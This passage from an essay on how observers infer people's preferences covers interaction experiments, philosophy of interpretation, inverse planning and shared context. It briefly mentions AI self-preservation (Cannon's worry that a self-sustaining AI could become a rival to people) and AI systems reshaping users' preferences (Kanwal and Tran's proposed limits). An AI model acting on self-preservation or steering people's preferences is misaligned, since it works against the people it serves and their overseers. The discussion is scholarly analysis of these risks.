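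Froese and colleagues removed the sounds and made the task cooperative. They told 17 pairs of people that they were teammates and should help each other. Each team played 15 one-minute rounds, and each player could click once per round, gaining a point for a correct click and losing one for a wrong click. The median player clicked correctly 92 per cent of the time. Players now distinguished the partner from the lure, since they clicked after 1.17 per cent of contacts with the partner, 0.65 per cent with the lure and 0.20 per cent with the fixed object.

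The partners also tended to succeed together. Both clicked correctly in 131 of the 255 rounds, and only one did so in 76. If all players had clicked correctly at the overall rate, independently of their partners, both would have succeeded in only about 112 rounds. Differences in skill between teams could explain part of this gap. However, when both players were right, their clicks often came within two seconds of each other, although neither could sense the other's click.

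After each round, players who had clicked rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings averaged 3.11 when both players had clicked correctly, 2.75 for players who alone had clicked correctly, and 2.89 for players who had clicked wrongly. Players who were right alone therefore did not feel their partner's presence more clearly than players who were wrong. Players also took turns more before joint successes, with one moving while the other kept still. A follow-up experiment, *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020), again linked a clear sense of the other person to mutual recognition.

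Froese and colleagues conclude that the interaction was part of each player's recognition of the other. Their results fit this conclusion, but they also fit a more traditional one, in which each player privately judged whether someone was there. A partner who waits, responds and takes turns gives the other player better evidence for that judgement. If both players had good evidence at the same time, they would click close together and both give high ratings. The experiment does show that cooperation made recognition possible in a setting where players had previously failed to recognise each other.

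In a version of the experiment reported in *Médiations techniques et sentiment de présence*, participants made more mistakes about who or what they had met when the signal came 300 or 600 milliseconds after the contact that caused it. Any theory in which people rely on getting a response would predict this, whether they use the response as evidence or as part of an exchange.

*Dancing together in virtual space* (Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), the most recent study, collected written reports of what the encounter was like from 54 people after each of their last six rounds. One participant compared it to a blind dance, "like leading and being led at the same time". Another had tried to catch the partner, then waited to be caught, and concluded that they were the catcher in that round. The first report sounds like participatory sense-making. In the second, the participant has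 a plan, forms an expectation about the partner and revises it when the partner doesn't act as expected. Both kinds of thinking seem to occur in the same simple task.

All these experiments test whether people can detect another agent. The players don't have to discover what their partner wants, because the experimenters have told both of them to look for each other. The results therefore provide little evidence about preferences and none about lasting ones.

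### Reading minds during an interaction

We deal with people and watch them almost at once, though interactionists contrast the two. Schönherr (2016), in *What's so Special About Interaction in Social Cognition?*, describes a boy who plots with his brother against their sister, plays with her for a minute and then goes back to watching her. It would be odd if he needed a quite different way of understanding her a few seconds after they stopped playing.

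Onlookers can also often work out what participants know. Suppose you help someone lift a pushchair onto a bus. You can tell what they intend because it is what you intend, and the two of you would fail if you had different aims. Schönherr, who takes the argument from the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, points out that a bystander who knows your intention can draw the same conclusion about the other person. You will probably pay more attention than the bystander, but you don't have a special kind of evidence. Overgaard and Michael add that films and plays would be dull if we could recognise feelings only in people we were interacting with. Being involved is sometimes even a disadvantage, as when a bystander to a heated argument notices that one person is sad and the other participant doesn't.

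These examples count against the view that understanding others always requires a current interaction, but Overgaard and Michael know of nobody who holds it. Interactionists can also point out that the pushchair example assumes the bystander already knows one person's intention. A participant knows their own intention without observing it, while a bystander has to find it out. A participant can also ask a question, make a suggestion or let go of the pushchair to see what happens, whereas a bystander can learn from the result but can't choose what to try.

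Schönherr also disputes the claim that successful interactions don't depend on mindreading, the attribution of beliefs and desires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Shannon Spaulding, in which Jack starts a conversation with Jill in a coffee shop, where both are working. She gives short answers, and after a while he leaves her alone. On the traditional account, Jack first believes that Jill wants to talk and then realises that she doesn't, while Jill believes that Jack is mistaken about her.

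Gallagher could say that Jack simply hears the reluctance in Jill's voice and responds to it. This would explain why he stops, but it explains less well what he does next. If he thinks she has a deadline, he may try again the next day, but if he thinks she dislikes him, he probably won't. Her voice and short answers could be the same in both cases, so whether he tries again depends on which reason he attributes to her.

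Di Paolo and De Jaegher accept that people sometimes need to reflect on others' behaviour in this way, and reject only the assumption that they always or generally do. Their *interactive brain hypothesis* goes further and concerns where this ability comes from. In its developmental version, the brain mechanisms behind social understanding took shape through skilled interaction with other people. In its stronger version, those mechanisms still depend on abilities that we mainly use for interacting, even when we are alone and thinking about someone else.

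The existing brain studies don't show whether this is right. One study found that being looked at or hearing one's own name activated the same brain regions as thinking about other people's minds. The researchers concluded that we attribute mental states to understand that someone is addressing us. Di Paolo and De Jaegher reply that mindreading could instead depend on mechanisms for being addressed. They acknowledge that the overlap in activity can't distinguish between the two explanations, and that nobody had yet produced the evidence their hypothesis needs.

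The philosopher Mitchell Herschbach raises a further objection to the constitutive claim in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, where he criticises the division into three roles. According to Schönherr, Herschbach thinks the claim confuses two kinds of thing, because an interaction between two people can't be a component of a mechanism in one person's brain. Di Paolo and De Jaegher's best defence is to distinguish a performance from the mechanisms that support it. The other cars in a race, for example, are part of the race but not part of the winner's engine. Similarly, an interaction could be part of two people's finding each other without being part of either brain. But this defence also makes the claim less threatening to traditional researchers, who can go on studying the mechanisms in each person's brain.

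De Jaegher, Di Paolo and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs debate much the same issue in *What does the interactive brain hypothesis mean for social neuroscience?* (2016), a dialogue. De Jaegher and Di Paolo set out the hypothesis in its strongest form, Adolphs objects from the classical view of cognition, and each side then answers the other. The mainstream view is that social cognition arises solely from events in the brain, while the interactive view is that it also requires causal relations between the brain and the social environment. Finding such relations wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a mainstream neuroscientist can agree that other people cause changes in a brain and still hold that the understanding takes place inside it.

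## What the two accounts imply about identifiability

Interactionists and supporters of inverse planning disagree about how people understand each other. Three questions are separate here: whether understanding someone feels like inference, whether the brain performs inference, and whether the evidence leaves only one possible answer about what a person wants. We can't answer the third by studying our experience or the brain. The two sides may seem to disagree about it because people who can simply see what others want don't need to work it out.

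### Seeing, inferring and having enough evidence

Much of the confusion comes from the *unobservability thesis*, the claim that nobody can observe another person's mental states. In *The Unobservability Thesis*, Overgaard (2017) quotes the psychologist Alan Leslie, who wrote that we can only infer these states because they are "completely hidden from the senses". Gallagher denies that they are hidden and concludes that we often have nothing to infer. Overgaard argues that we can't draw either conclusion until we know what "observe" and "infer" mean.

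Overgaard takes "inferring" to mean using some cognitive machinery beyond perception, because hardly anyone thinks we always work out others' mental states by conscious reasoning, and everyone agrees that we infer them if any processing in the brain counts. "Observing" is ambiguous too, because someone can see a cuttlefish without seeing that it is a cuttlefish. Whirling leaves may also let us see that it is windy, even though we can't tell moving air from still air by sight. Overgaard thinks the useful question is whether perceptual experience itself can present someone as angry. He doesn't settle this, but he gives some reasons to think it can.

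Even if we can perceive other minds, the evidence may fit more than one interpretation. In *Amodal Mind-Perception*, Roelofs compares perceiving minds to seeing a coffee cup. You see only the front, but you are aware, without conscious reasoning, that the cup has a back. Roelofs suggests that we are aware of the anger behind an angry face in a similar way, except that we can never go round to see the other side. The comparison also shows how perception can leave a question open, since the front of the cup would look the same if the back were chipped or missing.

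*Direct Social Perception and the Two-Systems Theory of Mindreading* (2026) explains that direct perception, if correct, would justify our belief in other minds much as seeing justifies our belief in external objects. This would be a good answer to someone who doubts that other people have minds. But seeing the front of a cup can justify believing that it has a back without guaranteeing that it does.

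Suppose two friends watch the person who chooses the park 71 per cent of the time. One sees at a glance that the person loves being in the park, and the other that the person loves the walk down. Neither is aware of reasoning, and the record fits both impressions. The observer who compared the open road with the closed one had to do a lot of conscious calculation, but ended up with a single reward, up to a constant.

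A Bayesian model can also describe people who don't perform Bayesian inference. Someone could work out in advance how confident an observer should be that Ben wants anchovies, for every starting opinion and every purchase, and print the results on a card. A person who looked up the answers would reach the same verdicts as Bayes' rule without applying it. Perception might work the same way, using answers shaped by evolution and experience. But if two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, the observer's verdict still depends on what they expected beforehand, however they reach it.

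### Describing behaviour more richly

Interactionists can reply that behaviour seems ambiguous only because researchers describe it too thinly. If an observer records only the path of a moving arm, many intentions will fit, but we don't normally see people this way. Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) likewise distinguishes raw behaviour, such as fingers moving along certain paths, from signing a cheque.

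In *On Direct Social Perception*, the philosopher Shannon Spaulding asks which mental states we could perceive without relying on other beliefs. According to Osler's *Is Direct Social Perception a banal thesis?* (2016), Spaulding allows only the goals of simple movements, such as grasping, and current emotions, such as anger. On this view, if someone reaches for a slice of cake, we have to infer from the context whether they will eat it or give it to someone else. Osler replies that if you know the person is a waitress, you see the reach as part of serving food, without having to think about the context separately.

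Osler may well be right about the experience, but the context is extra evidence whether we use it in perceiving or in inferring, as with the keys in Gallagher's example. It can also mislead us, since a waitress at the end of a shift may want the cake herself.

The results about inverse reinforcement learning don't depend on a thin description of behaviour. In the home-and-park world, the observer already knows that the person is going to the park, not just that their legs are moving, but still can't tell why.

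A richer description can still remove some ambiguities. Someone who hasn't heard that the road is closed will look surprised at the barrier, and that surprise distinguishes a false belief from indifference to where the road leads. Anna and Ben choose the coffee counter equally often, but Ben should look more pleased when the drink turns out to be tea.

Facial expressions could also separate the original person from the hill-walker. Suppose people smile 80 per cent of the time when they enjoy what they are doing and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, and count the hill-walker's mild pleasure in the park as no enjoyment. The probability of smiling on the way down and not smiling on arrival is then $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ for the hill-walker and $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ for the original person. An observer who started out thinking the original person's tastes nine times as common would, after seeing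 this, favour the hill-walker by 16 to 9. After a second outing of the same kind, the observer would be 97 per cent sure, whereas watching 10,000 trips without seeing facial expressions left the odds unchanged.

This calculation assumes that a smile shows how much someone is enjoying the present moment. The original person might instead smile on the way down because they are looking forward to the park. Suppose that faces show how satisfied people are with their choices, measured by the gap between the long-run value of the chosen action and the value of having the choice open. At a temperature of 1, the softmax rule gives

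$$Q(s,a)-V(s)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Potential shaping lowers both terms on the left by $h(s)$, so their difference stays the same. Facial expressions of this kind would add no information beyond the choice frequencies, and the original person and the hill-walker would smile equally.

No description of behaviour, however rich, can rule out the negated planner and reward, because smiles and tones of voice are part of the policy too. If someone loves the park and smiles there, the negated pair describes a person who hates the park and smiles at what they hate. An interactionist could answer that such a person is impossible, because smiling in the park is part of enjoying it. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about what enjoyment is, and nobody could learn it by watching the person more closely.

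### Whether there is a fact to identify

The usual definition of identifiability assumes that a parameter has a true value, and a realist about preferences accepts this. In *True Believers*, Dennett likens realism about beliefs to the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact about which observers can make good guesses. On the opposing view, *interpretivism*, having a belief is more like having style or talent. Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent and attributing to it the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and notes in *Real Patterns* that some critics of the comparison think centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, while others think they are obviously real.

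Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his mind. *Radical interpretation* is the problem of getting from those facts to what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis asks what makes an interpretation correct, not how to find one in practice. He answers that it must fit principles about people that we all take for granted.

Two of these principles bear directly on preferences. The *rationalization principle* requires the interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires that make Karl's action at least as good as any alternative open to him. The *principle of charity* requires the interpreter to attribute the beliefs and desires that the interpreter thinks Karl ought to have. Lewis allows for differences in experience, so Karl's beliefs should be roughly those our way of learning would produce from his evidence, and his desires roughly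 those our basic values would produce from his beliefs. The match is only rough because Karl's upbringing may, for example, have taught him to like raw eel.

For the person who always goes to the park and stays there, rationalization excludes the anti-greedy pair and the negated one, in which the person acts against their own reward. It allows a reward of zero everywhere, because every action is equally good to someone who wants nothing, and it allows the reward that gives 1 for whatever the person does. Charity makes both rewards implausible, since people like us want some things more than others, and seldom want to do something just because it is what they do. But charity gives us no reason to choose between the original person and the hill-walker, because both have ordinary human tastes.

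Charity therefore selects among interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well, which makes it a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three interpreters with different values would charitably interpret the same person differently. Lewis accepts that charity depends on the interpreter's opinion, and asks whether it would be better to rely on an opinion the interpreter doesn't hold. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that we need charity to attribute beliefs. If we did, he argues, traditional sceptical doubts about the external world couldn't arise, which he considers absurd.

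A realist treats charity as a guess about a hidden fact, and that guess could be wrong. An interpretivist like Lewis holds that an attribution is correct partly because it fits principles like charity. On this view, the negated person is someone who likes the park, described incorrectly.

Interpretivism handles the hill-walker differently. Lewis's interpreter knows what Karl would do in other circumstances, including how often he would try to leave home if the road were closed. So an interpretivist can agree with a realist that someone who has watched him only while the road was open is missing a fact about him. The two views differ only over hypotheses that agree on all the physical facts.

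### When several interpretations survive

Several interpretations might satisfy every principle equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that this happens with translation. If people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and a translator can make either fit by adjusting the rest of the translation. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how Donald Davidson, Lewis and Dennett extended this idea to beliefs.

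According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Davidson compared such indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The comparison works for rewards that differ by a constant, because they make the same choice best in every situation. It doesn't work for the original person and the hill-walker, because one would accept a lift to the park and the other would refuse it.

In 1974 Lewis wrote that if anyone proved that all the known principles allowed two perfect but different interpretations, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the principles. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that if the best interpretations do tie, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict, and that one option is to attribute to him only what they agree on. By Dufour and Hsiao's definition, a quantity is identifiable if all equivalent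 hypotheses give it the same value, so the attitudes on which the tied interpretations agree are the identifiable ones. Where the interpretations conflict, a realist thinks there are facts about Karl's attitudes that the observer doesn't know, whereas Lewis thinks there are no further facts to know.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Lewis's and Davidson's approach leaves too much indeterminate. Both philosophers relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person's preferences fix only the products of probabilities and values. For any suitably small number $c$, the observer can replace the probability $p$ and value $u$ of every prospect $X$ with

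$$p'(X)=p(X)\,\big[1+c\,u(X)\big],\qquad u'(X)=\frac{u(X)}{1+c\,u(X)}.$$

Each product $p(X)u(X)$ and the order of the values stay the same. The new probabilities still add up to 1 if the values are measured so that they average 0 over all possibilities.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example is Karla, who hopes for a successful career. Suppose she gives success with snow in London a probability of 10 per cent and values it at 4, and gives success with snow in Copenhagen a probability of 12 per cent and values it at 1. With $c=0.1$, the probabilities become 14 and 13.2 per cent, and the values 2.86 and 0.91. Her preferences are the same on both interpretations, but she considers success with snow in Copenhagen more likely on the first and success with snow in London more likely on the second.

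Other decision theories remove this ambiguity, but some assume conditions that ordinary people don't meet, for instance that for anything Karla wants there is always something she wants more. Others require the interpreter to know preferences that the physical facts don't reveal. Charity might help, since Karla ought to believe what her evidence supports, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the interpreter would first need to know what she takes her evidence to be and how likely she thought each outcome beforehand.

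Their argument assumes realism, so an interpretivist could answer that there is no fact about which outcome Karla considers more likely. That would be hard to believe if she had just checked both forecasts and could say which city was more likely to have snow.

### Preferences that change during the interaction

Realists and interpretivists can both accept that people form some of their preferences while dealing with others. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is true of preferences in general, and that AI systems increasingly take part in the process. Asking people what they want can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described it by its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. People's preferences also vary with whether researchers ask them to choose between options,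 rate them or price them, and people often come to value an option more after choosing it.

A researcher can identify how the wording changes patients' choices by giving each description of the treatment to a random half of them. The results don't show which wording brings out what patients really want, and some patients may have had no preference before anyone asked.

Preferences that change over time are even harder to identify. Suppose someone in the home-and-park world chooses the park 60 per cent of the time in spring and 71 per cent in autumn, and doesn't foresee any change in their tastes. The value of a step in the park may have risen from 0.45 to 1, or it may have been 1 all along while the person became less erratic and their temperature fell from 2.2 to 1. Closing the road helps less here because the two-environment theorem assumes that the reward stays the same. The observer needs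 an assumption about how preferences change, for example that they hardly change within a week.

Kanwal and Tran make preferences part of the situation that changes. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at time $t$, $b_t$ their beliefs and $x_t$ the state of the world. An AI system takes an action $a_t$ and presents information or options in a certain way, $m_t$. The next situation then follows a probability distribution that depends on all of these:

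$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t).$$

The system can't observe $\theta_t$ or $b_t$, so it has to infer them from what the person says and does. Inference is still an inverse problem on this account, and because interaction shapes preferences, the system has to learn how they change as well as what they are.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change people. It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate, for example, and they should still endorse the results afterwards. Another limit compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention:

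$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B.$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are, and $B$ is the most influence allowed. Since nobody can observe $\theta_t$, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation instead.

This substitute can miss large changes. If a system turned the original person into the hill-walker, none of their choice probabilities on the open road would change, so the measured influence would be zero even though the person would now hate the climb home. A test on the closed road would detect the change, but the researcher would have to know in advance to test there.

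Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits rest on normative choices, and that once preferences can change, someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. They discuss a rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues that is meant to avoid this decision by allowing only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every reward function being considered. Inaction always passes this test, so in practice following the rule would often mean doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran also point out that inaction is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, because leaving their preferences alone may harm them.

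In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon proposes changing the observer instead. Enactivism, De Jaegher and Di Paolo's school of thought, holds that what matters to an organism depends on how it lives and keeps itself alive. Cannon argues that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on what kind of being it is, so similar beings will have similar values. He concludes that developers should make AI systems as similar to humans as possible, with bodies, surroundings, tools and a precarious existence like ours. Such a system might notice the same things people do, and so consider more of the right hypotheses about what they want.

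Cannon concedes that similarity doesn't guarantee shared values, since humans are similar to one another and still threaten each other with nuclear weapons. More humanlike systems might also lose the advantages of a tireless machine. Shared needs can also cause conflict, as when two hungry people quarrel over the last slice of cake. A system that had to keep itself alive would have needs of its own, and Cannon himself describes how self-preservation could make AI a rival to people.

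Being humanlike and harmless would not be enough for an observer to know what a particular person prefers. Even a human who watches Anna and Ben choose a counter cannot tell which of them prefers tea.

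## How shared context narrows the possible preferences

A friend of Anna and Ben would probably know which of them prefers tea, because friends know far more about each other than a record of their choices would show. Some of that knowledge is *shared context*, which is whatever the observer and the person being observed both know or take for granted, such as the task, the norms of the situation, their relationship and their common history.

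Shared context can narrow the possible preferences in three ways. It can exclude some explanations of a person's behaviour, shift the prior odds between the remaining explanations, and give the observer something new to observe. Only a new observation is evidence about this particular person. The first two rely on assumptions from elsewhere, which can be wrong about the person.

### Cooking from a recipe

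Ben the shopper, who took a can of anchovies from a shelf of anchovies and tuna, shows the difference. Suppose he and the observer are cooking from a recipe that needs anchovies. The observer now starts out 90 per cent sure that Ben wants anchovies. With the same model of how he shops as before, the purchase raises this to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.86}{0.9\times0.86+0.1\times0.14}=\frac{0.774}{0.788}\approx0.98.$$

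The observer who knew only that Ben had never liked anchovies ended up at 24 per cent after the same purchase, and the difference is due entirely to the recipe.

But Ben may have been buying his own lunch, in which case the recipe is irrelevant and the observer is confident but wrong. Later purchases could correct the mistake. If Ben took tuna on his next three visits, the observer's estimate would fall from 98 to 19 per cent. An observer who treated the recipe as a guarantee and ruled out tuna from the start could never correct the mistake, because they would explain every can of tuna as another misread label.

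Suppose each observer is in the kitchen when Ben opens the anchovies and looks disappointed. If people look disappointed 80 per cent of the time when they have the wrong can and 10 per cent of the time when they have the right one, his expression divides the odds that he wanted anchovies by eight. The probability falls from 98 to 87 per cent for the observer who relied on the recipe, and from 24 to 4 per cent for the one who knew his tastes. Both still have to assume how facial expressions relate to preferences, but they have also learned something about Ben.

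An observer who is right about Ben's task knows what he is trying to buy, but may still not learn what he likes to eat. If Ben is shopping for the recipe, he will take anchovies 86 per cent of the time whether or not he likes them, so the purchase is no evidence of his tastes. An observer who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that he likes them should still think so after seeing him buy them.

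### Norms, roles and relationships

Social norms have a similar effect. Suppose 95 per cent of dinner guests who like the soup finish it, and politeness leads 85 per cent of those who don't like it to finish it too. An empty bowl then multiplies the odds that a guest liked the soup by only 1.1, while an unfinished one divides them by three. An observer who knows the norm learns more about people's preferences when they break it than when they follow it.

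Relationships determine which norms apply. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added them to the standard inverse planning model. They treat two people as a single planner who weighs the value of an outcome against the effort and the social discomfort of getting it. The discomfort of an action $a$ is

$$\text{discomfort}(a)=\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma},$$

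where $\text{risk}(a)$ measures how far the action exposes the two people to each other, $I$ runs from 0 for a completely formal relationship to 1 for a completely intimate one, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly closeness removes the discomfort.

For example, suppose two people at a food truck can either take bites from the same burrito or walk away. The burrito is worth 3 to them if they badly want it and 1 if they are mildly interested, and the observer considers the two equally likely. Sharing causes a discomfort of 3 for colleagues and none for a couple. The observer should draw the following conclusions under the softmax rule with a temperature of 1.

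| | Colleagues | Couple |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that they badly want it, if they share | 81% | 57% |
| Probability that they badly want it, if they walk away | 36% | 15% |

Colleagues who share a burrito must really want it, whereas a couple who walk away probably don't.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. Participants read short stories in which two people declined to share something, shared it carefully, with more effort (such as fetching a knife to cut the burrito), or shared it in a way that involved close contact. Participants gave their opinions before and after learning what the pair did. When the stories stated the relationship, people's inferences about desire followed the pattern in the table, and across the first two experiments the model's predictions correlated with people's changes of opinion at 0.991. A version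 of the model without social discomfort made nearly the same predictions for every relationship.

In the next two experiments, participants knew how much the characters wanted the food and had to infer their relationship. They took biting from the same burrito as a sign that the pair were close, but a weaker sign if the pair were very hungry or the knife was hard to get. The correlation was 0.987. The last two experiments replaced food with situations such as sharing earphones, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries. The correlation was 0.988, and still 0.977 when the weights were estimated only from the food stories.

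In the model, the relationship rules out some explanations but doesn't shift the prior odds, because all levels of desire and intimacy start equally likely. For example, someone who knows that two people sharing a burrito are colleagues can rule out that they share it because it feels natural to them. This depends on the rule that closeness makes such contact comfortable, which Chen and colleagues build into the model and expect people to know already.

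In every experiment, the participants learned either the relationship or the desire, because choices alone couldn't have separated the two. In the burrito example, the log odds of sharing equal the value of the burrito minus the discomfort. Colleagues who value it at 3 and feel a discomfort of 3 therefore behave like a couple who value it at 0 and feel none. An observer who mistook a secret couple for colleagues would be 81 per cent sure that they badly wanted the burrito, when the evidence supported only 57 per cent. The high correlations don't rule out such errors, because they measure only how well the model matched people's judgements about fictional characters.

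Chen and colleagues leave institutional roles, such as doctor and patient, for future work. Such roles can reverse the inference about how close two people are. A doctor may examine the body of someone they have just met, and an observer who knew about intimacy but not medicine would take the two for close friends. Norms also vary between communities. In some, people who hardly know each other eat from one dish, greet each other with a kiss on the cheek or mention what they earn, so an American observer might wrongly conclude that they are close.

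### What people assume about each other

The widest shared context is human psychology. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Stuart Armstrong uses it to explain how people understand each other despite the theorem he proved with Mindermann. He returns to Alice, the poker player who calls Bob's bet either to win his money or to charm him by losing. In practice, we would expect to learn her motive by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or by hearing what she tells her closest friends.

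Armstrong points out that these clues work only because we already assume a great deal about how people in love behave. An agent could want Bob but act, in every situation, exactly like someone who wanted money. We don't consider this possibility because such an agent wouldn't be human as we understand the word. Other people rule it out too, and they tend to agree about who is angry and whether drink impairs judgement. Armstrong therefore calls the problem of learning human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Developers could extract the normative assumptions people already make about each other and give them to an AI system.

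A commenter on the post objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. An observer has to infer how people interpret each other from what they say and do, and people sometimes interpret each other wrongly. Armstrong agreed that the assumptions are no easier to extract, but he didn't think the problem was insoluble. He suggested looking inside the brain for the models people make of their situation and the outcomes they label as better or worse within those models. The commenter replied that neuroscience can't yet do this, and that someone would have to decide which models count. For example, when you imagine what a friend wants, your brain contains a model with your friend's values rather than your own.

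Armstrong has a good reason to look for the assumptions first, because a single set could help to interpret everyone's behaviour. Knowing one person's values doesn't reveal anyone else's.

He also imagines an observer without these assumptions, an alien trying to work out what humans want. She notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then do what the powerful want, so the praise fits their behaviour better than the mockery.

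Trying to correct her would only give her more reasons to discount what we say. If we calmly took her aside to explain the mistake, she would treat the explanation as a polite formality. If we shouted it in public, other people would be shouting the opposite, and our outburst would rightly seem staged.

To test people's honesty, she could pick facts they have a motive to lie about and check whether they tell the truth more often in public or in private. This might change her mind about factual statements, but it would help less with statements about preferences, because she has no independent record of people's preferences to check them against. The story is invented, so it can't show how often false assumptions would survive so much evidence. Armstrong leaves open the possibility that a few correct assumptions and a lot of observation would be enough.

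Humans from different cultures share far more than humans and aliens would, but they explain behaviour somewhat differently. Macmillan's *Culture*, part of a psychology textbook, describes a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller asked people in the United States and southern India to explain everyday actions. Americans mostly referred to personal qualities, while Indians more often referred to circumstances, such as a man being unemployed. A figure caption about the same study, Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, adds that the difference was greater among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn at least part of it as they grow up.

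Morris and Peng report a similar contrast in *Culture and Cause*. American and Chinese students differed in how they perceived the causes of social events but not of physical ones. English-language newspapers put more emphasis on the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers covering the same crimes put more on the situation.

Suppose a man hasn't repaid a loan. One observer concludes that he doesn't care about his debts, and another that he has no money. The first explains his behaviour by the reward and the second by the options open to him, and the missed payments fit both explanations. A helper might lecture him if she accepted the first explanation, or help him find work if she accepted the second. Neither observer's upbringing can settle which explanation is right, but a new observation, such as his bank statement, could.

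Some psychologists doubt that everyone shares even the basic ideas. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard asks whether parts of what she calls the European-American theory of mind are universal, and reviews reports of cultural variation. But Miller's findings don't suggest that people anywhere explain a man's behaviour by supposing that he expertly pursues what he hates. Armstrong's argument therefore seems right about the absurd explanations, which shared psychology excludes. It is weaker where several sensible explanations remain, as in most everyday disagreements about what someone wants.

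### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

If people can't avoid relying on assumptions, we could judge how well they read minds by whether others agree. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) argues that people read minds well when they attribute mental states that others would recognise as plausible and appropriate.

The argument starts from the premises that observers see only a few of a person's actions and that the person is only partly rational. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, Maxi's mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. Most people say that he will look in the blue cupboard. Yet he might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green one, or believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. We ignore these possibilities because we share background assumptions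 with other people and suppose that Maxi shares them too. Similarly, if someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, we can't work out from rationality alone which preference is the mistake.

According to Apperly and colleagues, people narrow the possibilities in stages. First they rule out what the person couldn't be thinking, as a reader of *Anna Karenina* rules out the characters having opinions about smartphones. Past dealings with other people then influence which few candidates come to mind. Finally, they choose the candidate that a group, including the person concerned, would accept if it had time to discuss the question. This makes mindreading a joint activity even when done alone, because it depends on past interactions and on how others would judge the answer. Apperly and colleagues warn that general knowledge about roles and situations, such as what waiters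 and diners do, can bias these judgements when people rely on it too heavily.

In their example, Bruno has to choose a birthday gift from the whole office for Tulip, the head of department. He is confident that she would enjoy a wine tasting even more than the opera, but he chooses opera tickets because drawing attention to her liking for alcohol might be awkward. The tickets are a success, and everyone can accept that Tulip is the kind of person who likes opera. Opera suits the office as an answer, but Bruno knows it is the wrong answer if the question is what she would enjoy most.

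People in one group can also agree on a different answer from people in another. Apperly and colleagues describe an experiment by Yeung in which people interpreted a picture of a man with his daughter. Without any context, 60 per cent of young adults thought he was focused on what she was saying, and 20 per cent thought he was worried about news he had to give her. When participants first read that he was about to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80 per cent thought he was worried. Only 20 people took part in each condition. A further study found that adults in their fifties more often thought the man was annoyed with his daughter. The picture has no correct interpretation, but if the man were real, the two age groups couldn't both be right about him.

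Agreement between observers is good evidence only if each could have been wrong without the others. Suppose there are two equally likely explanations of someone's behaviour, and each observer picks the right one 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, three observers who agree are right 93 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, they are still right only 70 per cent of the time. For example, ten cooks who had all read the recipe would agree that Ben wanted anchovies, but they would all be wrong if he was buying his lunch instead of shopping for the recipe.

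Shared assumptions may still be reliable if people have had a chance to correct them. We live among the people we interpret, and they often object when we get them wrong. In a study by Lee and colleagues, which Apperly and colleagues also describe, young adults wrote stories about social situations that mattered to them and decided which interpretations were correct. When 2,612 other people were tested on the stories, they did better if they resembled the writer, but the best performers depended least on this resemblance. This is more encouraging than agreement among spectators, because the writers had been in the situations themselves.

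People can be wrong about themselves too, as Apperly and colleagues acknowledge, because they may explain their own behaviour with the same conventions they apply to others. Feedback corrects only the mistakes that someone notices, so if two explanations predict the same behaviour and objections, a community could believe the false one for generations.

Agreement on an explanation can even make it true. Apperly and colleagues think people hold themselves to the interpretations others expect of them. If Tulip's colleagues keep giving her opera tickets, she may come to love opera. Their belief that she loves it would then be accurate, but partly because they had changed what she wanted. Apperly and colleagues say their theory concerns how people read minds in practice and is compatible with different views of what makes an attribution true. An interpretivist could go further and treat ideal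 agreement as part of what makes an attribution true. For a realist, agreement is evidence only to the extent that it depends on what the person actually wants.

### Language models as a source of human assumptions

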